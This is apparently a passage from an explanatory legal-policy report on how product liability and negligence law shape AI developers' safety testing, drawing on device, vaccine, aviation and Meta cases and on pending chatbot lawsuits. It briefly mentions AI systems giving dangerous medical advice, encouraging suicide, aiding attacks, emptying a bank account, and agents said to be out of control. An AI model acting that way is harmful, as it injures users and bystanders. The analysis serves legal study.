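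*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examined how often 45 leading medical device companies applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and devices, to introduce new products between 1995 and 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 per cent less likely in any year to apply for a new device of the type at issue. The drop among its competitors in that category was about half as large. Applications in other categories did not fall, nor did patenting, and applications for the affected type of device recovered by about the second year after the lawsuit ended.

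Devices introduced during and after a lawsuit also seemed safer, because deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of their reported problems. Companies filed more safety-related patents while they were being sued. But Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate the risk of injury. Doctors may also have stopped using the devices on their sickest patients.

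Two earlier studies that Galasso and Luo summarise found that the threat of liability can encourage innovation. In one, large American companies with higher liability insurance premiums spent more on research, although that is only a correlation. In the other, medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability, compared with states that hadn't, plausibly because doctors who are less likely to be sued have less reason to buy safer equipment. By contrast, the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that courts may treat unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones, which could discourage a new product even if it is safer than the old one.

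### When a regulator has already approved the product

A demanding regulator may already make a manufacturer as careful as liability would, in which case lawsuits would raise prices without making the product safer. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) tested this idea on childhood vaccines. Since October 1988, a federal programme has protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits and compensated injured patients using a tax on each dose.

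Prices fell as predicted. Before the programme, the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) had attracted many lawsuits over neurological injuries. Its price, excluding the tax, fell by 34 per cent between 1988 and 1995. Prices of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, which had also faced high liability costs, fell by between 22 and 31 per cent. Prices of two comparison vaccines, which had attracted few lawsuits, stayed level or rose.

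The evidence on safety is much weaker. Philipson and colleagues compared five vaccines introduced before the programme with eight introduced after it. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reported adverse events per 100,000 doses and the newer ones 9.3, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few vaccines, the test could easily have missed a real change. The reporting system began only in 1990, so there was no record of the years before the exemption. Anyone could submit a report, whether or not the vaccine had caused the problem, and the study used the number of children of the recommended age as the number of doses.

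The adverse-event figures in the study by Philipson and colleagues are unreliable. The study describes DTaP, the vaccine that replaced DTP, as a safer version of it, but its figures show about twice as many adverse events per 100,000 doses for DTaP. The study therefore provides very little evidence about safety, though it provides good evidence that liability raised vaccine prices.

Injured patients could still get compensation under the exemption. The programme paid successful claimants about $1 million each on average, compared with about $420,000 per claim between 1980 and 1985, before the programme existed. It also spent far less on lawyers for each dollar paid out. Philipson and colleagues count this as a further advantage, but because patients could still be compensated, their study tests a switch from lawsuits to a compensation fund, not the effect of removing liability altogether.

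Galasso and Luo found that regulation can make lawsuits less necessary, but can also complement them by making them more effective. The FDA normally publishes reports of device failures and injuries, and claimants' lawyers search them for possible cases. But between 1999 and 2019, the agency let manufacturers of about 100 types of device file summary reports in a database hidden from the public, and it received 5.8 million of these reports. Manufacturers were more likely to face a lawsuit when a device had more public reports, but hidden reports made no difference.

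The study also examined a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protected manufacturers from many claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices fell relative to lawsuits over high-risk devices that had gone through a lighter review. This part of the study did not measure whether the protected devices became less safe.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

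Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argued that product liability probably isn't worth its cost for many widely sold products. They counted only the safety that liability adds beyond what pressure from customers and regulators already achieves. That pressure can be strong. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 per cent in 1982 after contaminated capsules killed seven people, and Audi's US sales fell by 69 per cent after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. Journalists and regulators watch popular products closely, so the companies that make them have a lot to lose. Polinsky and Shavell noted that studies of several such products had found no measurable improvement in safety from liability.

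Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument about compensation. Many victims already have insurance, and each dollar that reaches a victim through the product liability system costs more than a dollar in legal expenses. They did not call for immediate changes to the law, and they thought liability was more useful for products that sell in small numbers, which attract less attention.

In the same journal, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the evidence was too thin for such a broad conclusion. They also objected to treating product liability as only a tool for deterrence and insurance. In their view, it lets an injured person hold a manufacturer to account for a wrong, which an insurance payment cannot do. Polinsky and Shavell had expressly left fairness out of their analysis, so better data could not settle this part of the dispute.

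Goldberg and Zipursky have the stronger case on deterrence. A handful of studies that failed to detect an effect don't show that there isn't one, and the vaccine study shows how little such research can sometimes detect. Customers are an unreliable check on safety. A later US government study attributed the acceleration to Audi's drivers, so buyers may have punished the company for a fault its cars didn't have. Polinsky and Shavell themselves accept that customers respond weakly to harms that are rare, delayed, hidden or hard to trace. But their point about legal costs still stands, and a small improvement in safety may not justify those costs.

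They also make an exception for harm to strangers, such as fishermen whose catch is ruined by an oil spill. The case for liability is stronger there because strangers can't punish a company by refusing to buy from it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners should be a good example of Polinsky and Shavell's argument, because they have well-informed buyers and a strict regulator. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX passed this process and entered service in 2017. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

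Boeing had seen signs of the danger. In 2020, a US House of Representatives committee reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and found the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. Because the FAA had delegated this work, the people responsible for reporting problems worked for the company that stood to lose from those reports.

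Litigation revealed more, and the most revealing lawsuit came from shareholders rather than victims' families. The shareholders used their right to inspect company records and then sued Boeing's directors. In 2021 a Delaware court let the case proceed, citing evidence that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes and did not regularly discuss it. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Boeing settled most of the families' claims confidentially. In November 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in return for the families giving up punitive damages, so the main issue left for trial was the amount of compensation.

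Boeing also agreed in January 2021 to pay about $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for deceiving the FAA. That included $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. A year earlier, the company had estimated the cost of grounding the aircraft at more than $18 billion. The prospect of such losses did not prevent the crashes. One case can't show how Boeing would have behaved without liability, but it shows that a large company with a great deal to lose can still ignore a warning from its own tests.

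### What carries over to AI

The owner of the emptied bank account is a stranger to the AI developer, so even Polinsky and Shavell's argument supports liability in her case. Their doubts about liability apply more to people harmed by a popular chatbot they chose to use. Journalists would report on a dangerous chatbot, and its users could switch to another. But AI has no equivalent of the long clinical trials the FDA requires, so the regulatory pressure that Polinsky and Shavell rely on is much weaker.

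The vaccine study is a poor argument for protecting AI developers from lawsuits. Vaccine makers had to prove their products safe to a regulator that could refuse approval, and injured patients could claim from a fund. The Illinois audit is much less demanding, and no fund exists for people harmed by AI. Current arrangements look more like the FAA's use of Boeing employees, because developers run many of the important tests themselves. An independent auditor would improve on this, provided it sees the bad results.

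The aviation findings apply to some users of AI but not to bystanders. A business that lets a model make payments can limit its access or require a person to approve each transfer, and it might be less careful if it expected the developer to cover every loss. The account holder, as a bystander, had no such choice. Aircraft manufacturers could do little about a plane they had sold 18 years earlier, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it at any time. Ending the developer's liability for older models would remove a reason to fix them.

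Galasso and Luo's finding about public reports probably applies to AI. A public record of AI incidents could help victims trace the cause of their losses, which would make lawsuits more likely and strengthen developers' incentives to make their systems safer.

The effect of lawsuits on AI innovation is harder to predict. In medical devices, the slowdown stayed within narrow product categories, but one general-purpose model may serve thousands of uses, and a lawsuit over one of them could delay them all. A seven-year slowdown would also span many generations of models. The DuPont episode is a warning for suppliers of data, computing or open models that earn little from a risky use. It is less relevant to frontier developers, which sell access to their models directly and can raise the price to cover the risk.

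Most of these studies measure fairly common harms, such as hospital errors and minor aircraft accidents, because researchers need many cases to detect a change. None of them tests how a company behaves when a single accident could cost more than everything it owns.

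## How safety tests are used in lawsuits

Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful only if injured people can prove their cases. In most American lawsuits over AI, they have to show that the developer should have seen the danger and done something about it. The developer's own safety tests are often the best evidence on both points.

Suppose a company tests a chatbot and finds that it sometimes gives dangerous medical advice in long conversations. Its researchers estimate that this will seriously injure one user in a million. They propose a safeguard that would halve the injuries, but the company releases the chatbot without it. A user takes the wrong dose of a drug on the chatbot's advice, suffers permanent kidney damage and sues.

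### How the test reaches the court

The patient probably doesn't know about the test when he sues. His lawyers have to write the complaint from news stories, the company's published safety reports and whatever former employees will tell them. The company will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. If the judge denies the request, the patient may continue, but he hasn't proved anything yet.

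The plaintiff can then use discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. He can ask for the test report, the transcripts behind it and the emails in which staff discussed the safeguard. The company can ask the judge to keep these documents confidential, so the public may never see them. It can often withhold tests that its lawyers commissioned to prepare for litigation, but that protection doesn't normally cover routine tests before release.

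Federal courts don't let a claimant prove negligence or a defect by pointing to a safeguard that the company added after the injury, partly because allowing this would discourage repairs. California courts apply the same restriction to negligence but not to strict product liability. The restriction doesn't apply to tests run before the release.

The report also makes it hard for the company to argue that the injury was unforeseeable. The patient only has to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen this type of injury, not who would suffer it, and this company did foresee it. Ramakrishnan notes that knowingly releasing a model with a highly significant risk may justify punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment. This legal exposure is one reason a company might prefer not to test.

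### Whether leaving out the safeguard was careless

The Hand formula weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose the chatbot has 100 million users, each serious injury represents a loss of $10 million and the safeguard costs $50 million. The test implies 100 injuries, or $1 billion of harm. The safeguard would prevent half of that:

50 injuries × $10 million = $500 million

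The safeguard's cost should be compared with this $500 million, not the full $1 billion, because the other 50 injuries would happen even with the safeguard. It still prevents $10 of harm for every dollar it costs, so leaving it out looks negligent.

The company might reply that none of its competitors uses the safeguard either. Judge Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Hand still held the owner responsible because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

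This principle is especially useful against frontier developers. Because they are few and compete closely, they might all skip the same time-consuming test. Common practice is still relevant evidence, though. A developer will struggle to argue that a safeguard was impractical if even one competitor has installed it.

### How an unreliable test changes the answer

The test doesn't have to be very accurate, because the safeguard costs far less than the harm it prevents. The two would be equal if the true rate were one injury per 10 million users, a tenth of the estimate. A larger error can mean that the safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents.

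| What turns out to be true | Harm the $50 million safeguard would prevent | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test is accurate | $500 million | Yes |
| The true rate is one injury per 20 million users | $25 million | No |
| The test has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise there is no risk | $50 million on average | Break-even |
| The safeguard stops only 2 per cent of injuries | $20 million | No |
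| The test missed failures, and the true rate is three per million | $1.5 billion | Yes |

A court is supposed to judge the company by what it knew or should have known when it released the chatbot. The experts will therefore argue about what the company should have concluded from the test at the time. The company's expert might say that the simulated patients asked stranger questions than real patients do. The patient's expert might say that real conversations run longer than the simulated ones, so the test understated the danger. In federal court, the judge must first decide whether each expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony.

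Even if a test of one million simulated users found no serious failures, the true rate could still be about three injuries per million, which would make the safeguard well worth its cost. Ruling out the break-even rate with 95 per cent confidence would require a test of about 30 million simulated users with no serious failures.

A company that doubts an alarming test result can also be negligent if it doesn't test again. Suppose its researchers think there is only a 5 per cent chance that the result is right, and that the danger is negligible if it is wrong. The safeguard would then prevent $25 million of harm on average but cost $50 million, so skipping it would not be negligent under the Hand formula. But if a better test costing $1 million could show whether the result was right, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that the company needed the safeguard. Its average spending would be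 $1 million + 5% × $50 million = $3.5 million, and it would still prevent the same $25 million of harm. Skipping the second test would therefore be negligent under the formula.

The burden of a safeguard includes any loss of usefulness. If this one also blocked good medical advice, and that cost the average user more than $4.50, the total burden would exceed $500 million, so omitting it would be reasonable. Ramakrishnan considers the ability to weigh such losses a major advantage of negligence over strict liability, because a developer captures only part of the benefit its model brings to other people.

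### Defective design and missing warnings

The patient could also claim that the chatbot's design was defective and point to the safeguard as a safer alternative. The company's researchers have already estimated how well the safeguard works, which would help him show that it was feasible.

The same test can lead to a different result in a design defect claim because the company has more to prove. In a negligence case, the patient must prove that the company was careless. California's standard jury instruction on design defects, which Ramakrishnan quotes, requires him to prove only that the design was a substantial factor in his injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider the severity and likelihood of the harm, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's cost and disadvantages. These are much the same factors as in the Hand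 formula, but if the test evidence is evenly balanced, the patient loses the negligence claim and wins the design defect claim.

A company can also learn from a test what to warn users about. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes might be inadequate if the company knows that the chatbot's medical advice becomes dangerous in long conversations. It is often hard to prove that a person would have acted on a better warning, so some courts presume that they would have. Lawyers call this the heeding presumption.

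### Whether the safeguard would have prevented this injury

The patient's strongest point so far, that the safeguard would have halved the injuries, isn't enough to prove causation. It means there was a 50 per cent chance that the safeguard would have protected him, and civil courts generally require more than that. He could narrowly fail to prove causation even with overwhelming evidence of carelessness.

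The plaintiff needs evidence that the safeguard would have worked in his own conversation. An expert could run the transcript through the safeguard 100 times, and if it blocked the dangerous advice in 90 of those runs, he would have a strong case. This kind of evidence is rarely available for drugs or chemicals, but it is available for chatbots if the company has kept the old version of the model.

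Causation is harder to prove if the company never ran a safety test. An injured patient, for example, must show that the test would have revealed the problem, that the company would have responded and that its response would have prevented the injury. If the chances of these three steps are 80 per cent, 80 per cent and 50 per cent, the combined chance is 32 per cent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that this difficulty is a reason to hold AI developers strictly liable.

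Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules on causation when they have good evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In an earlier case, a crew member went overboard, and nobody noticed he was missing until more than five hours after he was last seen. The ship's captain did not try to rescue him. The court awarded full damages, though nobody could show that a rescue attempt would have succeeded.

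These precedents should help someone like the patient, but they apply less clearly to a skipped safety test than to an abandoned rescue. A captain who turns back is looking for one person, while a general safety test might have found many other problems and missed the one that injured the patient. Ramakrishnan himself says Calabresi's version of the rule may be unusually generous to claimants.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

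As of early December 2026, none of the leading American chatbot cases appears to have led to a finding on whether a developer tested carefully enough. Most of what the public knows about testing in these cases comes from allegations.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* got furthest. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A 2025 ruling let most of the case proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it and four related cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, so no jury heard the evidence. Ramakrishnan takes the ruling as some evidence that people harmed by egregious chatbot behaviour will be able to take negligence claims to a jury. It is weak evidence, because the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

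In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the safety testing itself is at issue. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI moved up the release of its GPT-4o model to beat a Google launch by one day and cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. They also allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. Several other families make similar claims. A bank suing over the death of a woman killed by her son also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

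OpenAI has responded that Adam already had a mental illness, which is an argument about causation. Even if the family proves that the testing was rushed, they may still have to show that longer testing would have changed how the chatbot treated him.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. Lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco in October and expect them to join the coordinated cases. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

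Headlines can make procedural rulings sound more important than they are. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports an April 2026 ruling in a related federal case. OpenAI had argued that the court should drop the case because the family had also sued in state court. The judge disagreed, but his decision did not concern how OpenAI tested ChatGPT.

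The lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise a different problem, because a criminal used the chatbot to hurt other people. OpenAI first argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company. Another survivor sued in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). The court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's requests.

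A safety test would help the victims counter only part of OpenAI's defence in these cases. It might show that ChatGPT sometimes helps people plan attacks, which would make this type of crime foreseeable, but it could not show that a particular user was planning one. To prove that the company should have alerted the police, the victims would probably need records of what it learned from monitoring that user's conversations.

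### Lawsuits by state governments

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. The states also allege that it rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

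Internal test results are easier to use when a state sues a company for misleading the public than in a personal injury case. If the results contradict what the company told customers, they help show that it deceived them, and the state doesn't usually have to prove that better testing would have prevented harm to a particular person. But the penalties may not go to the people who were hurt.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and a federal judge sent that case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Nine state courts may therefore consider much of the same evidence about testing and reach different conclusions. None appears to have decided yet whether the allegations are true.

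In November 2026, four non-profit organisations filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in California. They accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of losing control of AI agents, and seek a court order against the companies rather than damages.

### Letting the failure count as evidence

The patient could spend years and a great deal of money obtaining the test and finding an expert to explain it. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would let him reach a jury without the test or the expert if he proved that the chatbot had clearly malfunctioned and that the malfunction had injured him.

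The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old negligence doctrine for accidents that don't ordinarily happen unless someone has been careless. Ramakrishnan suggests two tests for whether a model has malfunctioned: whether its behaviour would have been a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person had done it, as with the bank-account theft, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. The patient would have to rely on the second test, since bad medical advice isn't normally a crime.

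In the milder version of the rule, the jury may infer carelessness from the malfunction but doesn't have to. In the stronger version, the company loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care. Under either version, a company that tested thoroughly could defend itself with its test records, which would not help it under strict liability.

One practical reason Ramakrishnan does not require experts is that they may be reluctant to testify against a developer. Former employees of frontier developers founded and staff many of the leading independent testing groups, and some may still own shares in those companies. The groups also depend on developers for access to models. Academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

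Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts also examine an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. This could help when internal documents are missing, but a system's safeguards don't show which tests the company skipped or which warnings it ignored.

One objection to the malfunction rule is that it would give claimants less reason to investigate. Lawsuits can expose dangerous company practices, and the bad publicity may deter companies more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan answers that claimants would still look for evidence of serious wrongdoing, because it can increase their damages. The detailed allegations in *Raine* support him. He also thinks it is unfair to make an injured person with a good case bear extra costs so that the public can learn more.

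A more serious problem is that careful developers' models also fail. Suppose half of developers are careful, and their chatbots cause 50 serious injuries per 100 million users, while careless developers' chatbots cause 100. If all the chatbots have the same number of users, the chance that a given injury came from a careless developer is 100/150, or 67 per cent, which is more likely than not but far from certain. If careful testing reduced careful developers' injuries to one per 100 million users, the chance would be 100/101, or 99 per cent. The rule is therefore fairest for failures that careful developers can almost eliminate, and Ramakrishnan's examples are extreme, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide.

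### The case for product liability

Product liability could make a claim easier to prove without a new negligence rule. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that Raine's family argue ChatGPT is a defective product because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. To win on that ground, they would not have to prove that OpenAI's testing was careless. The traditional justification for this is that a manufacturer knows how it made a product and an injured customer does not. That reasoning applies at least as well to a chatbot as to a bottled drink.

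Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app was one. In 2023 a California trial judge held that social media platforms were not products under the state's law, but let negligence claims against them continue. That decision doesn't bind the judge in the San Francisco cases, but OpenAI can cite it to argue that its software isn't a product.

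Ramakrishnan accepts that product liability may be justified for egregious failures but sees two problems with relying on it. The first is that it covers only products sold or distributed commercially. It would not cover a model stolen from the developer or one used only inside the company, and it probably would not cover one given away without a commercial motive. Negligence can cover all three.

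Second, product liability directs the jury's attention to the finished product. If a developer failed to run a test, or its staff failed to notice that a user was misusing the model, asking jurors whether an "alternative design" would have been better is confusing. The negligence question, whether the company behaved as a reasonably careful one would have, fits those failures better. Claimants can often bring both claims, but Ramakrishnan worries that the design question would still influence how jurors think about negligence.

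For people harmed by a consumer chatbot, product liability seems the better route where courts allow it, since the company has clearly distributed the chatbot and the transcript shows how it behaved. Product liability is much less useful for harm from a model that never left the company.

### Bills that would make lawsuits easier

California has already made some AI lawsuits easier. One state law bars defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. Another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Under either law, the patient would still have to prove that the company was careless or the chatbot was defective.

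The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers under product liability principles. That would undercut OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product, but claimants would still have to prove a defect and causation, so test results would remain important. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

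In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a separate draft that aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages from developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The draft's effect would depend on which part of a claim it made easier to prove. The patient already has a report proving the company knew of the danger, so his main difficulty is proving causation. Someone suing a company that never ran the test would gain more from a presumption of carelessness or defect, which European product law already provides in some cases.

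## Whether liability discourages testing and disclosure

The patient injured by the chatbot can use the company's test report only because the company ran the test. A developer that looks for a danger and finds it creates evidence against itself. Its lawyers might therefore advise it not to look, not to record what it finds, or not to publish the results. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling for frontier AI, because society relies on developers to discover the dangers.

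Customers create a similar incentive, since bad test results also hurt sales. In other industries, regulators counteract this incentive. US agencies can require tests of chemicals, reports of hazards in consumer goods and recalls of cars. The new state laws on frontier AI put much less pressure on developers.

### When ignorance is cheaper

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a flaw that would cause $400 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw, and a $20 million safeguard would then prevent half the harm. Without the test, the expected harm is $40 million. With it, the expected cost of the test, the safeguard and the remaining harm is

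$1 million + 10% × ($20 million + $200 million) = $23 million

so society gains $17 million from the test. Whether the developer also gains depends on how often victims recover their losses. The table assumes strict liability and gives expected costs in millions of dollars.

| How often victims recover | Developer's cost without the test | Developer's cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 40 | 23 |
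| 20 per cent of the time, with or without a test report | 8 | 7 |
| 20 per cent without a test report, 60 per cent with one | 8 | 15 |

If victims always recover, the developer's costs are the same as society's, so it runs the test. Shavell and Louis Kaplow proved a general version of this in 1992. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises their result as showing that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about their risks as society would want. But if the test report helps victims win, as in the last row, the developer saves $7 million by not testing.

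The problem is smaller when the developer can fix what it finds. If the safeguard prevented 90 per cent of the harm, testing would cost the developer $5.4 million even in the last case, and the developer would still test. Liability is therefore most likely to discourage developers from looking for dangers that they can detect but only partly prevent.

Insurance can also discourage companies from learning how risky they are. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may prefer to buy insurance at the price for an average risk rather than find out whether its own risk is high and pay accordingly.

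### Which liability rule makes it worse

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives a company more reason than negligence does to avoid evidence that its model caused harm. Under strict liability, a victim who proves causation has nearly won. Under negligence, the victim must also prove that the company was careless, so evidence of carelessness matters more. He gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a model that criminals could use for cyberattacks. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that an attacker used it. If it lets anyone download the model, attacks are more likely, but victims will struggle to trace them to the model. Both rules give the developer a reason to choose the riskier release, but under negligence a jury might decide that the choice was itself careless.

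Evidence of what a company knew is more damaging to it under negligence than under strict liability, because it helps prove fault. Under strict liability, that evidence doesn't affect whether the victim gets compensation, but proof that the company knew of the danger can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks the harm would outweigh the benefit, because ordinary compensation can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

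### Lawyers and researchers at Meta

It is hard to measure how often companies avoid learning about risks, because a test that nobody runs leaves no results. The most detailed public evidence comes from disputes over Meta's research on young users of its social media and virtual reality products. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told a US Senate committee in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that the company's lawyers blocked entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and made researchers redesign others to collect less incriminating information. Meta denied that its lawyers edited results and said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022.

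In a consumer protection case against Meta, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (October 2025) found that the company's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" research on teenagers to reduce its liability. The judge had reviewed four internal documents from 2022 and 2023. Communications with lawyers are normally confidential, but she found probable cause to believe that this advice had furthered a crime, fraud or other misconduct, and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She did not decide whether misconduct had occurred. A Meta spokesperson called the discussions routine and appropriate, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

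Other courts have been more sympathetic to Meta. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reported in January that a federal judge in California had refused to apply the same exception to certain Meta research documents. A federal magistrate judge also rejected an attempt by state attorneys general to obtain lawyers' messages about a slide deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). But in July 2026 the local appeals court let the D.C. order stand, finding no "clear and indisputable error" in it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

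Meta's internal research helped plaintiffs win cases against it. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had failed to protect minors from sexual predators and had misled the public about safety, and Meta was ordered to pay $375 million (Harvard Gazette, 2026). The evidence unsealed in that month's trials included a 2020 report listing weaknesses in Instagram's protection of children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*. The lesson should be that Meta needed to act on its research sooner, but that is more expensive than doing less research, which a cautious lawyer might recommend instead.

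AI developers have been unusually open about the dangers of their products. The complaint that the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs filed against developers quotes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX on how badly AI could go wrong. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to "push hard to tone down the candor". They add that developers will probably cite the same warnings in their defence, as evidence that they took the risks seriously.

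### Whether a company can safely avoid testing

A company that did not know about a danger can still be liable, because a court can find that a reasonable company would have tested for it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer has the knowledge of an expert and a duty to test its product, with more research for greater dangers. If courts applied this duty accurately, the developer in the example would have good reason to test. It would meet its duty by testing and installing the safeguard when needed, and would spend $3 million on average, compared with expected damages of $8 million if it skipped the test. Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence liability can encourage too much research. Shavell, writing alone, showed that the result depends on whether courts judge the decision to investigate or only the precautions that followed.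 Victims must also prove that the missing test would have prevented their injury.

Records of testing can protect a company from liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that thorough documentation makes AI safer and also reduces a careful developer's legal risk, because the developer can show a court what it did and why. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records could reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. AI companies already cite their testing when they are sued. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed "thorough testing", including tests related to users' mental health.

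This defence depends on how reliably courts recognise good care. In the example, testing costs the developer less than staying ignorant only if it expects to pay for less than a quarter of the harm that remains after it installs the safeguard. A company that fears juries will sympathise with injured plaintiffs may expect to pay more. Records also protect a company only if it acts on what it finds. Kierans and colleagues themselves describe how, before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. It did so even though Japanese law already made nuclear operators strictly liable without any cap.

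A legislature that wants companies to test their products would have to require the tests as well as publication of the results. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modelled companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones, and customers can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. Compulsory disclosure stops companies from hiding bad results, so they have less reason to test. Customers learn more from each test, but companies run fewer of them, and the public can end up worse off. The problem persists under negligence but disappears under strict liability, because customers who will receive full compensation don't need to know the risk. The model leaves out bystanders, who can't avoid a dangerous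 product by declining to buy it.

Compulsory testing also detects only the risks that the required tests cover. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

All these answers are weakest when nobody knows what to look for. Suppose two companies' models are harmless separately but cause serious damage when they work together, and no researcher has thought to test them together. A court is unlikely to blame either company for skipping a test that nobody had proposed. Both companies could have excellent records of every other test, and a legislature could not have put this one on its list.

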